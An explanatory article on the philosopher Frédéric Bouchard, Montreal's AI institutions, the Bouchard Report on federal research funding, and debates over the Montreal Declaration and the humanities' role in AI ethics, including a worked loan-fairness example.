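# Frédéric Bouchard on AI ethics and the role of the humanities

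## Who is Frédéric Bouchard, and what is his place in Montreal's AI institutions?

Frédéric Bouchard is a Canadian philosopher of science and the dean of the Faculty of Arts and Sciences at the Université de Montréal. He sits on the board of Mila, the Quebec Artificial Intelligence Institute, and chairs the board of Bibliothèque et Archives nationales du Québec (BAnQ), Quebec's national library and archives. His public remarks on AI concern the role of the social sciences and humanities in the field.

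AI ethics is the study of how AI systems ought to be built and used, and who is responsible for their effects. Some of its questions are old philosophical ones, such as what makes a decision fair. Others belong to law or sociology, and many require knowledge of how the systems work, so universities argue about who should study them. In one model, computer scientists do the technical work and ethicists comment on the results. In interdisciplinary research, several disciplines frame and answer a question together, which requires more of everyone involved. Researchers in Montreal have had this argument within one university, which produced much of the city's AI research and also started the Montreal Declaration, a 2018 statement of ten principles for the responsible development of AI.

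### A philosopher of biology

According to his profile at CIRANO, a Montreal research centre, Bouchard earned his first two degrees at the Université de Montréal and a doctorate in philosophy at Duke University in 2004, then held a postdoctoral fellowship in Toronto. By 2008 he was back at the Université de Montréal and winning teaching prizes.

Bouchard's career shifted toward leadership roles from about 2012. He joined the board of Quebec's funding agency for research on society and culture in 2012. In 2014 he became president of the Canadian Philosophical Association, director of CIRST (an inter-university centre for research on science and technology) and the first holder of his university's ÉSOPE chair of philosophy. Acfas, the French-language association for the advancement of knowledge, elected him president in December 2015. He was associate vice-rector for research at the university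 from 2015 to 2017, and became dean on 1 June 2017.

Bouchard studies, among other things, what counts as an individual in evolution. The usual answer starts with organisms. A rabbit, for example, has clear boundaries, lives and dies as one thing, and has offspring. Bouchard's 2018 chapter *Symbiosis, Transient Biological Individuality, and Evolutionary Processes* (abstract on PhilPeople) considers colonies and communities of organisms, whose boundaries are less clear. A standard example in this field is the Hawaiian bobtail squid, which houses glowing bacteria that hide its silhouette from predators at night and expels most of them each morning. The squid and bacteria reproduce separately, but for some hours they work as one unit, and how well they do so affects whether either survives.

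Bouchard and Antoine Dussault took a related idea further in a 2017 article on ecosystems, one of the papers in CIRST's *Publications Frédéric Bouchard*. They argue that ecosystems can evolve by natural selection even though they have no offspring, because they differ in how well they hold together over time. The textbook version of natural selection requires differences in reproduction. On their account, a species' function in an ecosystem is its contribution to the ecosystem's propensity to persist. Not every philosopher of biology will accept that persistence is enough, since it is hard to see how adaptations could build up without generations that inherit them.

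None of this is AI ethics, though his other subject, the relationship between science and society, is closer to it. He co-edited a reference book on that subject, *Sciences, technologies et sociétés de A à Z* (2015), and wrote its entry on epistemology, the theory of knowledge. He comes to AI having thought about how sciences work and what the public can expect of them, but he has not specialized in algorithms or their regulation.

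### How the AI boom reached his university

Yoshua Bengio joined the Université de Montréal in 1993 and built a laboratory there to study neural networks, when many researchers in the field saw little value in them. Around 2012, deep learning (training many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data) began to beat other methods at recognising images and speech, and funding followed within a few years.

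In 2016 the Université de Montréal and its partners created IVADO, a university consortium for AI research, training and knowledge transfer, with C$93.6 million from a federal fund for research excellence. The same year, Google gave Bengio's laboratory C$4.5 million and opened a research group in the city. The 2017 federal budget put C$125 million into a national AI strategy built on three institutes, one of them Mila. Mila, previously one professor's laboratory, has since 2017 been a partnership between the Université de Montréal and McGill University, in close collaboration with the engineering school Polytechnique Montréal and the business school HEC Montréal, according to Mila (2018).

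Bouchard was in the Université de Montréal's research administration when the first large grants arrived, and he became dean of its Faculty of Arts and Sciences the year after IVADO began. The faculty includes the department of computer science, so he oversees both Bengio's department and the philosophy department.

IVADO sought a second round of funding from the federal fund in 2022. The Université de Montréal applied with HEC Montréal, Polytechnique Montréal, Université Laval and McGill for a programme named R3AI, after its aim of making AI "robust, reasoning and responsible". SDGs Universities' *Towards a ‘robust, reasoning and responsible’ AI* describes the bid and includes the university's interview with Luc Vinet, its former rector and by then IVADO's chief executive. The fund awarded the programme nearly C$125 million in 2023.

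IVADO named Véronique Guèvremont, a law professor at Université Laval, as scientific co-director for innovations and societal implications, to develop the programme's human and social sciences side (IVADO, 2023). She was also responsible for collaboration across research fields and for the consortium's strategies on equity, diversity and inclusion and on engaging Indigenous communities. The appointment gave the social sciences real standing in the management of a large AI programme, but the brief is very wide for one person, and parts of it, such as the equity strategy, are institutional duties more than research.

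### The board of Mila

Mila splits authority between a board of directors and a Scientific Council. The scientific director chairs the council and sets the direction of research, while a president runs the institute with an executive team. The board and the council appointed the seven members of the committee that selected a new scientific director in 2025, according to Mila's announcement of the result. A board member therefore has an indirect say in who leads the research, but does not decide what the researchers study.

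That change of director ended a long period under the founder, Bengio, who had been scientific director since May 2018. In March 2025 he became scientific advisor, and Laurent Charlin of HEC Montréal took over for the interim, according to HEC Montréal's *Laurent Charlin appointed Mila's interim scientific director* (2025). Hugo Larochelle, who had led Google's research laboratory in Montreal, got the permanent post that September. In an interview for BetaKit's *New era at Mila as Hugo Larochelle named scientific director*, he said his priorities were to maintain the quality of research, help professors and students commercialise their work, and support new start-ups. In 2018 Mila had defined its mission as training, research, technology transfer and "social dialogue". Larochelle did not include social dialogue among his priorities, though one interview is thin evidence of a change of course.

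Bouchard joined the board at the start of Bengio's term. Mila's interim board elected twelve volunteer directors on 14 May 2018, and they divided evenly between universities and business:

| From universities | From business and finance |
|---|---|
| Frédéric Bouchard, dean, Université de Montréal | Pierre Boivin, Claridge (chair of the board) |
| Marie-Josée Hébert, vice-rector for research, Université de Montréal | Michael Sabia, Caisse de dépôt et placement du Québec |
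| Martha Crago, vice-principal for research, McGill | Anne-Marie Hubert, EY Canada |
| Benoit Boulet, associate dean of engineering, McGill | Magaly Charbonneau, iNovia Capital |
| Eugénie Brouillet, vice-rector for research, Université Laval | Alexandre Le Bouthillier, Imagia |
| François Bertrand, research director, Polytechnique Montréal | Josée Morin, corporate director |

The Caisse, which Sabia then headed, invests Quebec's public pension money, so the board represented public as well as private capital. Hébert ran the research office in which Bouchard had served until the year before. Bouchard was the only philosopher among the twelve, but he probably wasn't elected to bring philosophy to the board. Mila listed him by his office, as it did the other university members, and the dean whose faculty includes the computer science department is an obvious choice whatever his discipline.

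Eight years later, most of the directors have left, but the mix of backgrounds is much the same. Mila's *Board of Directors* lists eleven people, of whom six are university administrators and four are company executives. Boivin, still the chair, is both chancellor of McGill and vice-chair of Claridge's board. The newest members are Charles Brindamour, who runs the insurer Intact, and Alanna Watt, a neuroscientist and McGill's dean of science. Mila (2026) announced both appointments on 23 June 2026. Only Boivin and Bouchard are on both the 2018 list and the current one. Judged by length of service, Bouchard is closer to the centre of Mila than an ordinary outside director would be.

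### Library, journals and the posts he holds now

His other roles as chair have more to do with books than with computing. Érudit, a Montreal consortium that publishes scholarly journals online, mostly in the social sciences and humanities, announced his appointment as chair while he was still in the university's research office. The appointment must date from 2015 or early 2016, because he signed Érudit's *Annual report 2015–2016* as chair and used it to thank Dominique Bérubé for filling the role from 2012 to 2015.

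By a decree of 16 March 2022, the Quebec cabinet appointed Bouchard chair of BAnQ for five years to replace Ginette Gaulin (Gazette officielle du Québec, 2022). The law requires the chair to qualify as independent, and board members receive only their expenses unless the government decides otherwise. BAnQ spent C$119.7 million in 2024–25 and had 680 staff, according to its *Rapport annuel de gestion 2024-2025* (2025). That year it also led a feasibility study for a bank of cultural and government data in French and Indigenous languages.

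Bouchard also chairs the university's institute for plant biology and sits on the boards of two public health networks, according to *Frédéric Bouchard, C.Q., FRSC* (2025), a biography from the Council of Canadian Academies (CCA), which convenes expert panels on public policy. He chaired the federal advisory panel that produced the 2023 Bouchard Report on research funding.

Bouchard was still dean in September 2026, when UdeMnouvelles' *Rentrée universitaire* (2026) quoted him welcoming Montreal's former mayor Valérie Plante to the faculty as an invited expert. He very probably still has his seat at Mila, since the current list of directors includes the two who joined in June. His term at BAnQ runs to March 2027. The latest confirmation that he is president of Érudit is its 2024–25 annual report, which includes a message he signed as president. The latest source for the plant biology chair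 and the health boards is the biography of March 2025.

### What kind of speaker this makes him

Bouchard speaks from his training when he discusses the nature of scientific knowledge or what a society can ask of its researchers. When he argues that AI needs the humanities, he is also a dean whose departments would gain if others agreed. This is less reason to doubt him than it seems, because his faculty also includes computer science. He would benefit from an AI boom even if it left philosophers out, so if he wanted only growth, he would not need to mention them.

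Bouchard's views on Mila are harder to judge, because Canadian law obliges the directors of a corporation to act in its interest and boards generally deliberate in private. Any praise from him therefore deserves less weight than an outsider's would, and public criticism would deserve a good deal. If he says nothing about one of the institute's decisions, readers can infer very little about what he thinks of it.

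It also helps to check in what capacity Bouchard is speaking. When he testified to a House of Commons committee on 23 February 2026, openparliament.ca (2026) gave his title as dean and added "As an Individual". That left him free to say that the government had not enacted the key recommendations of his own panel. In BAnQ's annual report he writes as chair, and only one sentence of his message is about AI. He writes that we want AI to be widely adopted and also want to make our organisations more human, and he lists this as one of several paradoxes of the age. On the following page, the chief executive, Marie Grégoire, promises that BAnQ will pursue its own work on AI with humanity and ethics.

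## What has he said about philosophy, the social sciences and AI?

Bouchard has said a good deal in public about how governments should fund research, but very little about AI. His clearest dated statement on AI is one sentence in BAnQ's annual report about wanting both more AI and more human organisations. General searches turn up no interview or op-ed by him on the subject, though the archives of Le Devoir, La Presse, Radio-Canada and Acfas's magazine may well hold one, since journalists often call the deans of large faculties. Anyone looking for his case for the humanities in AI has to infer most of it from his remarks about research in general.

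### The record from 2022 to 2026

On 15 December 2022, Bouchard gave a talk to his university's retired professors on trust between citizens and experts, *Le rapport de confiance entre citoyens et experts* (Bouchard, 2022). The notice of the talk gives only a title and a biography, so we can't tell from it what he concluded or whether he discussed AI, which would have been a natural example two weeks after the release of ChatGPT.

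At about the same time, as the new chair of the federal panel on research funding, he gave University Affairs an interview that did not touch on AI (*New advisory panel hopes to bring fresh look at research support*). He said public grants had made his whole academic life possible, which left him with "a moral obligation to serve when asked". He wanted to know how well the granting agencies could support interdisciplinary and international projects, such as a large study of climate change with European partners. He contrasted the United States, which has built up one science foundation over 70 years, with Britain, which restructured its whole system in 2018, and asked, "Should Canada improve its support structure, or rethink it?" He also defended smaller universities, whose impact he thought no single measure could capture.

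In spring 2023 he presented the panel's findings to historians and philosophers of science at Congress, Canada's annual social sciences and humanities gathering. According to Van Giessen's (2023) paraphrase of the talk in *What is the future of Canada’s research support system?*, Bouchard distinguished two ways of starting a project. In investigator-driven research, a scholar proposes the question and looks for money to pursue it. In mission-driven research, someone outside the university has a need, and researchers propose ways to meet it.

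On 4 June 2025, he opened a Montreal conference with the philosopher Céline Spector, on a panel about fifty years of research in the social sciences and humanities. According to the organisers' description in the Fonds de recherche du Québec's *Programme 2025, Colloque conjoint FRQ-CNRS* (2025), the panel would discuss the idea that these disciplines are becoming more important and more strategic. The programme does discuss AI in its foreword, where Marie Gaille and Louise Poissant write that recent developments in AI and social networks call for critical reflection from these disciplines more than ever. Bouchard probably agrees with them, but he did not write the foreword.

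Most recently, in testimony to a House of Commons committee in February 2026, he complained that the government had not enacted his panel's key recommendations.

### What the Bouchard Report recommends

Those recommendations are the most detailed statement he has signed about how disciplines should work together. He signed them with six colleagues, including a chemist, a geneticist and a dean of management, so they are a group compromise about research funding and cannot be taken as his personal view of AI.

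Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Report of the Advisory Panel on the Federal Research Support System* (2023), known as the Bouchard Report, begins with how Canada funds academic research. Most grants come from three councils, to which Parliament assigned separate fields: natural sciences and engineering, social sciences and humanities, and health. If a computer scientist, a sociologist and a nurse wanted to study how hospital staff use a diagnostic AI system, for example, their project would span all three fields without fitting comfortably within any one council. Many researchers in this position told the panel that they struggled to get funding. The councils had set up a joint committee to review such proposals, but few succeeded.

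Governments had dealt with the problem by adding joint programmes one at a time. One of these, the Canada First Research Excellence Fund, pays for IVADO. In 2017 the government created a committee of agency heads to coordinate the system, but gave it no power to change how the councils operate.

The panel proposed a new agency, the Canadian Knowledge and Science Foundation, which would run mission-driven research and take over most interdisciplinary programmes, including the fund behind IVADO. The three councils would remain independent and continue to fund projects that researchers propose. The panel had looked at Britain, which merged seven research councils and two other funders into one body, and saw early signs that the merger had added administrative complexity and brought less coordination than intended.

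The panel put the word "knowledge" in the agency's name partly so that researchers in the arts and humanities would see a place for themselves in it. It also warned that mission-driven programmes exert "a strong gravitational pull towards certain disciplines or topics", and asked the agency to encourage researchers from the social sciences and humanities to lead projects. The panel was asking for more than their inclusion on teams, since whoever leads a project has a large say in what question it addresses.

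The panel did not want all research to be interdisciplinary. Some researchers had complained that funders can hinder good work within one discipline by requiring mixed teams, and the panel agreed that the system could favor interdisciplinary research too much. Research still needs experts, and most of them train in a single discipline.

The Bouchard Report mentions AI only in passing. The panel names it as one of the fields with their own federal strategy, and lists the economic changes it causes among the problems a government may want researched. Social scientists would thus study AI's economic effects, but the panel didn't discuss whether they should help design AI.

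The panel worked for about three months and heard from more than a thousand people and groups, 682 of them through an online questionnaire. That is decent evidence that researchers find the system frustrating, but weaker evidence that interdisciplinary projects produce better results, because people who apply for grants have an interest in there being more grants. Bouchard also had first-hand knowledge of the system, since according to the CCA he sat on the council of the social sciences and humanities agency from 2018 to 2022.

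### What the government has done since

The government took up the idea of a new agency in its 2024 budget but changed it substantially. It proposed a "capstone" organisation that would incorporate the three councils, according to CAUT, the national association of university teachers. The panel had wanted an agency alongside the councils, and placing one above them is closer to the British model that had made the panel cautious, though much would depend on how much independence the councils kept. CAUT asked for safeguards on this point, including peer review free of government interference and support for the full range of disciplines.

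The research councils CIHR, NSERC and SSHRC consulted researchers in June and July 2024, according to their *What We Heard*. Vats, an assistant deputy minister, told a House of Commons committee that the capstone was central to the government's plan to modernise research support. One speaker in Parliament said that many of the more transformative projects cut across the social sciences, humanities and health sciences, and concluded from the Bouchard Report that Canada needs a way to combine them (openparliament.ca).

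The panel's proposals have won agreement more easily than funding. The panel had called for the councils' core budgets to grow by at least 10% a year for five years, or about 61% in total. In its November 2025 budget, the government instead cut the granting agencies' funding by 2%, according to University Affairs' *Federal science cuts may have ripple effect on universities* (2026). Universities were relieved because the government had asked almost every department for cuts of 15%.

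Interdisciplinary research still gets federal money. In May 2026 the government announced more than C$168 million for research, part of it for high-risk interdisciplinary projects, according to the Tri-agency Institutional Programs Secretariat's *Government of Canada invests over $168 million in Canada’s research ecosystem* (2026). The secretariat's *Government of Canada announces major investment in Canadian researchers and research institutions* (2026) announced a further package of more than C$813 million on 23 October. The secretariat ran the joint programmes in 2023, when the panel proposed moving them to the new agency. It was still announcing such grants in October, which suggests that the move had not happened.

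François-Philippe Champagne, who had launched the panel as minister of innovation, was finance minister by then and tabled the next budget on 5 November. In *Budget 2026*, an analysis for the advocacy group Evidence for Democracy, Bains (2026) writes that the budget made targeted investments in science and left big questions open about the future of Canadian research.

The CCA says the 2024 budget reflected many of the panel's recommendations. Bouchard's complaint two years later does not contradict this, since a government can put a proposal in a budget and never carry it out.

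### The argument in four premises

None of this yet gives a reason why philosophers or sociologists should have a part in building AI systems. One can reconstruct the argument as follows:

1. Designing an AI system involves choices about values.
2. Technical skill does not settle those choices.
3. Other disciplines have knowledge that bears on them.
4. That knowledge helps most when it comes early.

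Therefore, people from those disciplines should take part in the design of AI systems from the start.

Bouchard has stated a general version of premise 3. He and his panel wrote that complex social problems need perspectives from many fields, and AI design is plausibly such a problem. Premise 4 is at most implicit in the panel's wish for project leaders from the humanities. Gaille and Poissant come closer to stating it in their foreword for the Fonds de recherche du Québec. They write that researchers used to call in philosophers and sociologists to judge whether the public would accept an innovation, and now invite them as full partners. Both writers work for bodies that fund these disciplines, so they have a stake in this being true. No dated source has Bouchard stating premise 1 or 2. They are added here because the argument does not apply to AI without them.

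### A lending example

An invented example helps to test premises 1 and 2. A bank uses an AI tool to flag loan applicants who are likely to default. The bank tests the tool on past borrowers from two groups, A and B, with 100 people in each. In group A, 50 people defaulted, and in group B, 20 did.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Defaulters | 50 | 20 |
| Good borrowers | 50 | 80 |
| Defaulters the tool flags | 40 (80%) | 16 (80%) |
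| Good borrowers the tool flags | 10 (20%) | 4 (5%) |
| Share of flagged people who default | 40 of 50 (80%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |

The tool treats the groups alike by two measures. It flags 80% of defaulters in each group, and a flagged borrower in either group has an 80% chance of defaulting. But borrowers who would repay are four times as likely to be flagged, and so to lose the loan, in group A as in group B.

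It is tempting to think that a better engineer would fix this. Some arithmetic shows why it isn't so easy. Call the share of defaulters that the tool catches its catch rate, and the share of flagged people who really default its precision. Then, for any group:

share of good borrowers flagged = catch rate × (1 − precision) ÷ precision × (defaulters ÷ good borrowers)

With a catch rate and a precision of 80%, the first part is 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 0.2. Group A has one defaulter for every good borrower, so the result is 0.2 × 1, or 20%. Group B has one defaulter for every four good borrowers, so the result is 0.2 × 0.25, or 5%. As long as the groups default at different rates and the tool makes some mistakes, the bank cannot have all three equalities.

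It can choose which one to give up. Suppose it wants to flag only 5% of good borrowers in group A too, and to keep precision at 80%. The formula then allows it to catch only 20% of the defaulters in group A, or 10 instead of 40, so it would lend to 30 more people who will not repay. The cost would fall on shareholders, on other customers through higher interest rates, or on the borrowers themselves, for whom a default can be a disaster.

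Calculation can't settle which equality matters most, because that depends on whose concern should come first. An applicant who would have repaid cares about her chance of being wrongly refused, while a loan officer needs to know what a flag means. The engineer can help by telling both of them exactly what the trade-offs of each option are.

If the bank simply maximises profit, it has decided that a wrongful refusal matters only as lost income, which is itself a view about values. The law may prescribe an answer, in which case legislators have made the choice and the engineer applies it. The strongest objection is that a more accurate tool would shrink the conflict and a perfect one would remove it. That is true, and a good reason to want skilled engineers, but the bank has to choose until the tool is perfect.

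The example supports premise 2 quite well, but premise 1 only in part, because plenty of work on AI, such as making a model run faster on the same chip, raises no comparable question. Premise 1 should therefore be that some design decisions involve choices about values. The conclusion must then be that these decisions need other disciplines, though many other decisions do not.

### What would the other disciplines add?

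Even when a choice isn't technical, philosophers and sociologists may be no better at making it. Premise 3 is true only if they know something useful, which is easier to argue for the social sciences than for philosophy.

The tool takes the default rates of 50% and 20% as given. An economist would ask whether people in group A paid higher interest on their earlier loans, since expensive loans are harder to repay. If so, part of the difference comes from the bank's past decisions, and a tool that learns from these records will carry them forward. A historian might know that lenders once avoided the neighbourhoods where group A lives. A lawyer can say which distinctions between applicants are legal. These facts can change what a reasonable person thinks the bank should do.

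Philosophers have less of this kind to offer. They have long argued about fairness without agreeing, so a bank that hires one will get that philosopher's view. But they can show the bank what each option commits it to. If the bank defends its tool because a flag means the same in both groups, a philosopher will ask whether it would still do so if wrongful refusals differed between the groups by twenty to one. This kind of questioning exposes bad reasons fairly reliably but doesn't show which option is right, and the argument for the humanities is stronger when its defenders admit this.

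The case for coming early (premise 4) is also mixed. Before anyone trains the tool, someone decides whether it should predict, say, a single missed payment or a loan the bank never recovers. All the later work depends on this decision, so reversing it means collecting new data and starting again. An adviser who arrives a week before launch can do little more than approve or object. But someone who has worked on a system for two years may find it hard to judge impartially, and a finished tool is easier to test than a plan. A sensible bank would want one person involved when it chooses what to predict and another to examine the result.

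### Can engineers learn the ethics themselves?

A sceptic could accept all this and still see no need for philosophers on the team. Engineers are clever, and the ethics relevant to a lending tool is not impossibly hard. Computer scientists and statisticians worked out much of the mathematics of fairness themselves. One person who understands both the system and the moral question may well do better than two who barely understand each other. Members of a mixed team also have to spend time explaining their fields to one another.

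Part of the answer is that learning the ethics takes time. An engineer can learn the main theories of fairness in a few weeks, but needs far longer to learn to interview borrowers well or to read old lending records without being misled. A philosopher who takes a programming course faces a similar problem.

In the remaining cases, the sceptic may be right, and the argument then leads to a different conclusion. The Bouchard Report defines interdisciplinary research as work that crosses the boundaries of disciplines and integrates knowledge from two or more of them. One person can meet this definition, so an engineer who has mastered the relevant ethics and social science is doing interdisciplinary research alone. But other people still have to produce that knowledge and teach it to her. On this version of the argument, philosophers would contribute to AI mainly by educating computer scientists,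 and less often by joining project teams. For a dean with both departments in his faculty, that would be a question about the curriculum.

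## What do universities owe the public when their research feeds an AI boom?

The public paid for much of the research behind Montreal's AI industry and will live with the results whether or not it wanted them. On one view, a university that helps create such an industry therefore also has a duty to study the industry's effects and to involve the public in deciding what the industry should do. Universities already study society, so the duty to study the effects is fairly easy to accept. Involving the public is more contentious, because nobody elected the professors and citizens already have a parliament. Defenders of public involvement can answer that legislators usually act after companies have built the systems, while university researchers know what is coming earlier than almost anyone.

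Bouchard takes no position on either duty in any dated source. His remark to University Affairs about an obligation to serve when asked comes closest, but this view requires universities to do much more than that.

### Writing the Montreal Declaration

Bouchard's colleague Marc-Antoine Dilhac, a philosophy professor at the Université de Montréal, started the Montreal Declaration and headed the committee that drafted it, according to the credits of the project's report, Déclaration de Montréal (2018). On 2 and 3 November 2017, the university and the Fonds de recherche du Québec held a forum in the city's convention centre for experts in fields from computer science to the social sciences. At its close, the organisers presented a preliminary text built on seven values: well-being, autonomy, justice, privacy, knowledge, democracy and responsibility. A committee of nine, including Dilhac, Bengio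 and the American philosopher Peter Railton, had written the text. They kept it simple and uncontroversial to leave the public room to interpret and complete it.

From February to October 2018, more than 500 people took part in about fifteen workshops, mainly in Quebec. Some lasted three hours in a public library and others a full day. The organisers gave each table a short story set in 2025. In one, an algorithm predicts that a defendant will reoffend, but it does not account for a new rehabilitation programme because no data on it exist yet. The judge goes against the algorithm's recommendation and puts the defendant on probation. Participants named the ethical problems in their story and proposed measures for 2018 to 2020. They then wrote a newspaper front page from 2020 announcing one of them.

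Eight residents at one library table discussed self-driving cars. They worried that hackers could attack a central traffic system, that traffic would flow better in rich districts than in poor ones, and that people would lose the freedom to change their route on a whim. On their front page, they announced a course in public libraries on living with self-driving cars. The course would also teach residents how to join the city committee that makes decisions about the cars.

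Dilhac's group published the final text in December 2018, with ten principles. Justice had become two principles, equity and the inclusion of diversity. Solidarity, prudence and environmental sustainability were new, and knowledge no longer had a principle to itself. Several of these changes follow concerns that participants had raised, so the public had some influence on the wording. However, most participants were between 19 and 34, and a large majority had studied beyond secondary school.

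The organisers had a mathematical reason for holding many small meetings. In the eighteenth century, the Marquis de Condorcet showed that if the members of a group judge independently and each has a better than even chance of being right, a majority vote is more likely to be right than any one member, and the advantage grows with the group. If each person has a 60% chance, a majority vote among three people is right about 65% of the time, and among eleven about 75%. If each has only a 40% chance, the effect reverses, and a majority vote among three is right about 35% of the time.

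Condorcet's theorem assumes that people vote independently, but people influence one another when they talk. The organisers accepted this because they expected information and debate to make each participant more likely than not to be right, and they held more sessions because they could not enlarge each one. The theorem supports their approach less than it seems to, because it applies to votes on a question with a right answer, and there may not be one for how rich and poor districts should share the street. The tables also discussed different stories, and the researchers used their judgement to combine the results.

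Bouchard had been dean for five months when the forum opened. He is not listed among the report's authors, committee members or credited staff. The only Bouchard on the list of workshop participants is a Serge Bouchard, but that list includes only people who agreed to have their names published. At least three of the eighteen people credited with the Declaration worked in his faculty: Dilhac and Christine Tappolet in philosophy, and Bengio in computer science. A dean doesn't direct what professors write, so their work on the Declaration doesn't make him an author of it.

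### What the Declaration can and cannot do

Most of the ten principles are easy to agree with until someone applies them. Under the principle of responsibility, AI must not lessen people's responsibility for decisions. A person should make the final choice when a decision affects someone's life, quality of life or reputation. Under the principle of democratic participation, the people affected should be able to get reasons in language they understand, similar to those a human decision-maker would owe them.

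The two principles would require the bank with the loan-screening tool to let a loan officer overrule it and to give each refused applicant an explanation. They would not help the bank choose between equal rates of wrongful refusal across groups and flags that indicate the same risk in both groups. The principle of equity rules out discrimination, but supporters of either choice would claim to be avoiding it. The principles are deliberately unranked, and their relative weight depends on circumstances.

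One clause under responsibility is also less protective than the rest. The authors think it unreasonable to blame the people who developed or used a reliable system if it causes harm in normal use. They also hold that only humans can be responsible for what follows from an AI system's recommendations, so the injured person may find that nobody is responsible for the harm.

The Montreal Declaration has no legal force. According to openparliament.ca, Dilhac told a House of Commons committee that he and his colleagues wanted it to guide later laws and industrial standards. He compared it to the Helsinki Declaration, the doctors' code for research on human subjects. Though it isn't binding either, the Helsinki code came to matter because ethics boards and medical journals insisted on it, and no comparable bodies do this for the Montreal Declaration.

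The Montréal Declaration's list of signatories, *The organizations and companies that signed the declaration*, includes 306 organisations, among them private companies, Montreal's university hospital and Quebec's chamber of notaries. A count of individual signatories is harder to find.

For *Rapport sur la mise en pratique de la notion de responsabilité*, Bretel (2023) contacted nearly 150 of the organisations that had signed the Declaration to learn what it had changed, and obtained about ten interviews. The organisations that replied were probably among the more committed. Even so, Bretel concluded that organisations were still working out which ethical and legal problems applied to them. Many had signed the Declaration as a general code of ethics despite having little to do with computing. In the interviews he summarises, nobody describes a product that a company altered or dropped because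 of the Declaration. Bretel did the research at Mila with Dilhac among his supervisors, so nobody involved had a reason to play down the Declaration's effect, which makes this modest result more believable.

One respondent said the engineers in their organisation delegate responsibility to an ethicist, who follows the project from design to market. Defenders of interdisciplinary work want this kind of early involvement, but it is a strange way to apply a principle against shedding responsibility, because the engineers have passed theirs to a colleague.

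Efforts to apply the Montréal Declaration have been small. Its news page lists a grant of C$13,276 for a project on access to AI for people with disabilities, a model code of ethics for health professionals, and a summer school that drew about 40 people from 20 countries in 2023. One talk at an industry day in June 2024 was about putting the Declaration into practice, according to the day's summary, *Action IA* (2024). These efforts are useful, but most of them teach or advise people who already want to listen.

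### IVADO's programme and BAnQ's databank

IVADO has far more money for responsible AI, on paper. Its federal grant of nearly C$125 million is more than nine thousand times the disability grant. Three of the Declaration's eighteen authors, including Bengio, held posts at IVADO when they wrote it. Searches turned up no figure for the share of the grant that goes to the social sciences and humanities. Even a large share would prove little, because it could fund either research on whether people should accept AI or research on how to make them accept it.

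Bouchard appears to have made no public statement about the programme, apart from his panel's proposal to move the fund that pays for it.

BAnQ's databank is closer to his own responsibilities as chair. Its French and Indigenous-language material is meant for training AI systems, and in 2026 the project was in an experimental phase. It could serve the public well, because AI systems tend to perform worse in languages that make up little of their training data. But BAnQ would then be supplying the AI industry as well as protecting its collection. An author whose book is in the national library has not agreed to let a company train a model on it, and Indigenous communities may want to decide for themselves who uses their languages.

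Two of the Declaration's principles conflict here. It supports open data as a shared resource, but it also says people should keep extensive control over their personal data. Neither principle settles who should decide about a community's songs. Bouchard has made no known statement about the databank. The project is young enough that consulting people now could still change its rules.

### The critics

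Martin (2021), in *L'éthique de l'intelligence artificielle, ou la misère de la philosophie 2.0*, argues that AI ethicists serve the industry they claim to judge. As he sees it, the people who run global capitalism have chosen AI as a new source of profit and control, and academic ethicists reassure the public. Most are utilitarians or liberals in the tradition of John Rawls. They take the technology's advance as given and add principles afterwards. They never ask whether a different economic system would produce different technology, so their work mainly helps people accept the technology they are getting.

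Some of Martin's argument does not fit the Montreal case. He mocks ethicists for asking whom a self-driving car should kill, but the organisers of the Montreal workshops deliberately avoided that question. Participants at one table worried about the power of the large technology companies, and asked who would pay for displaced workers if those companies avoided tax. The final text's principle of equity requires AI to help eliminate domination based on differences in power, wealth or knowledge. Martin's argument is also hard to test. He treats moderate criticism of AI as another way of legitimising it, so almost anything an ethicist does short of rejecting capitalism would confirm his view.

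Martin's argument about effects is stronger. A company can sign a text against domination and show customers its signature without changing anything it does. Dilhac's testimony to the Commons committee also gives Martin some support. Dilhac gave three reasons for consulting citizens: AI concerns everyone, experts alone cannot settle moral dilemmas in a diverse society, and only participation can sustain the trust needed to deploy AI. The last reason makes consultation a means to deployment. Anyone who thinks a particular system should not be deployed would prefer that the public continue to distrust it.

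Raso (2024) reaches a related conclusion in *Responsible AI* without a theory of capitalism. Raso, a law professor at McGill, uses the Montreal Declaration as her main example of a movement in which technologists and their allies regulate themselves, and she compares that movement to corporate social responsibility. The movement's members use terms that resemble those of public law but commit them to less. They offer "transparency" where the law would give a right to notice or access to information, and explanations where it would require reasons that justify the decision. For example, someone who loses a welfare benefit may learn exactly how the software scored her and still have no grounds for appeal.

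Raso also thinks the movement misunderstands AI. Its members contrast artificial with natural intelligence, and so separate the software from the officials, databases and agencies that produce a decision together with it. Their focus on future risks leads them to overlook the harm that older systems have already done.

The Declaration supports both points. Its preamble opens with the idea that machines can now do complex tasks once thought reserved for natural intelligence, and the workshops used stories set seven years in the future. The authors knew the history, since they trace decision algorithms in health care back to the 1950s, and a future setting lets people discuss a system before anyone has built it. But the workshops would have offered little help to a citizen with a complaint about last year's benefit decision.

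"Self-regulation" fits less well, because public bodies funded the project and Dilhac told the committee that industry must stop trying to write the ethical principles itself. But one of the eighteen authors, Joelle Pineau, was both a McGill professor and the director of Facebook's AI laboratory. One author falls far short of industry control, but her presence shows how hard it is to separate the university from the companies in Montreal. Raso herself describes the movement as neither quite private nor quite public, and accepts that it has had some success in guiding lawmakers.

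A team led from the Institut national de la recherche scientifique (INRS), a Quebec research university, asked AI researchers for their views on the AI boom. In *Sciences et dissonances*, Chartier-Edwards, Grenier and colleagues report a wide gap between the way Canadian governments and media promote AI and the situation of the researchers, who struggle to get enough money, data and computing power in a field dominated by American industry. They also conclude that media hype and low public understanding leave the governance of AI partly outside democratic control. The Declaration's workshops could hardly have prevented that, since they involved 500 people in a country of some 40 million. If universities do have a duty to involve the public, the Declaration was a small first step toward meeting it.

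### Does influence require taking part?

The Declaration addresses the main objection to setting rules for AI, which is that doing so may amount to endorsing it. It replies that criticism alone would neither stop innovation nor change its direction, and urges critics to join in. That claim about criticism is too strong, because refusal sometimes works. Raso notes that San Francisco, Oakland and Somerville, Massachusetts, have banned their police from using facial recognition.

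A better version of the defence is that insiders learn about a system while its designers can still change it. Outsiders usually learn of it later, but they can object without risking a grant or a working relationship. Montreal's universities employ both insiders and outsiders. McGill is a partner in Mila and also employs Raso. The federal council for the social sciences and humanities funded her research and the INRS study, so these critics did not depend on AI programmes for money. Martin's article is available through Érudit, whose board Bouchard chairs. But the people who build AI systems may not read these critics.

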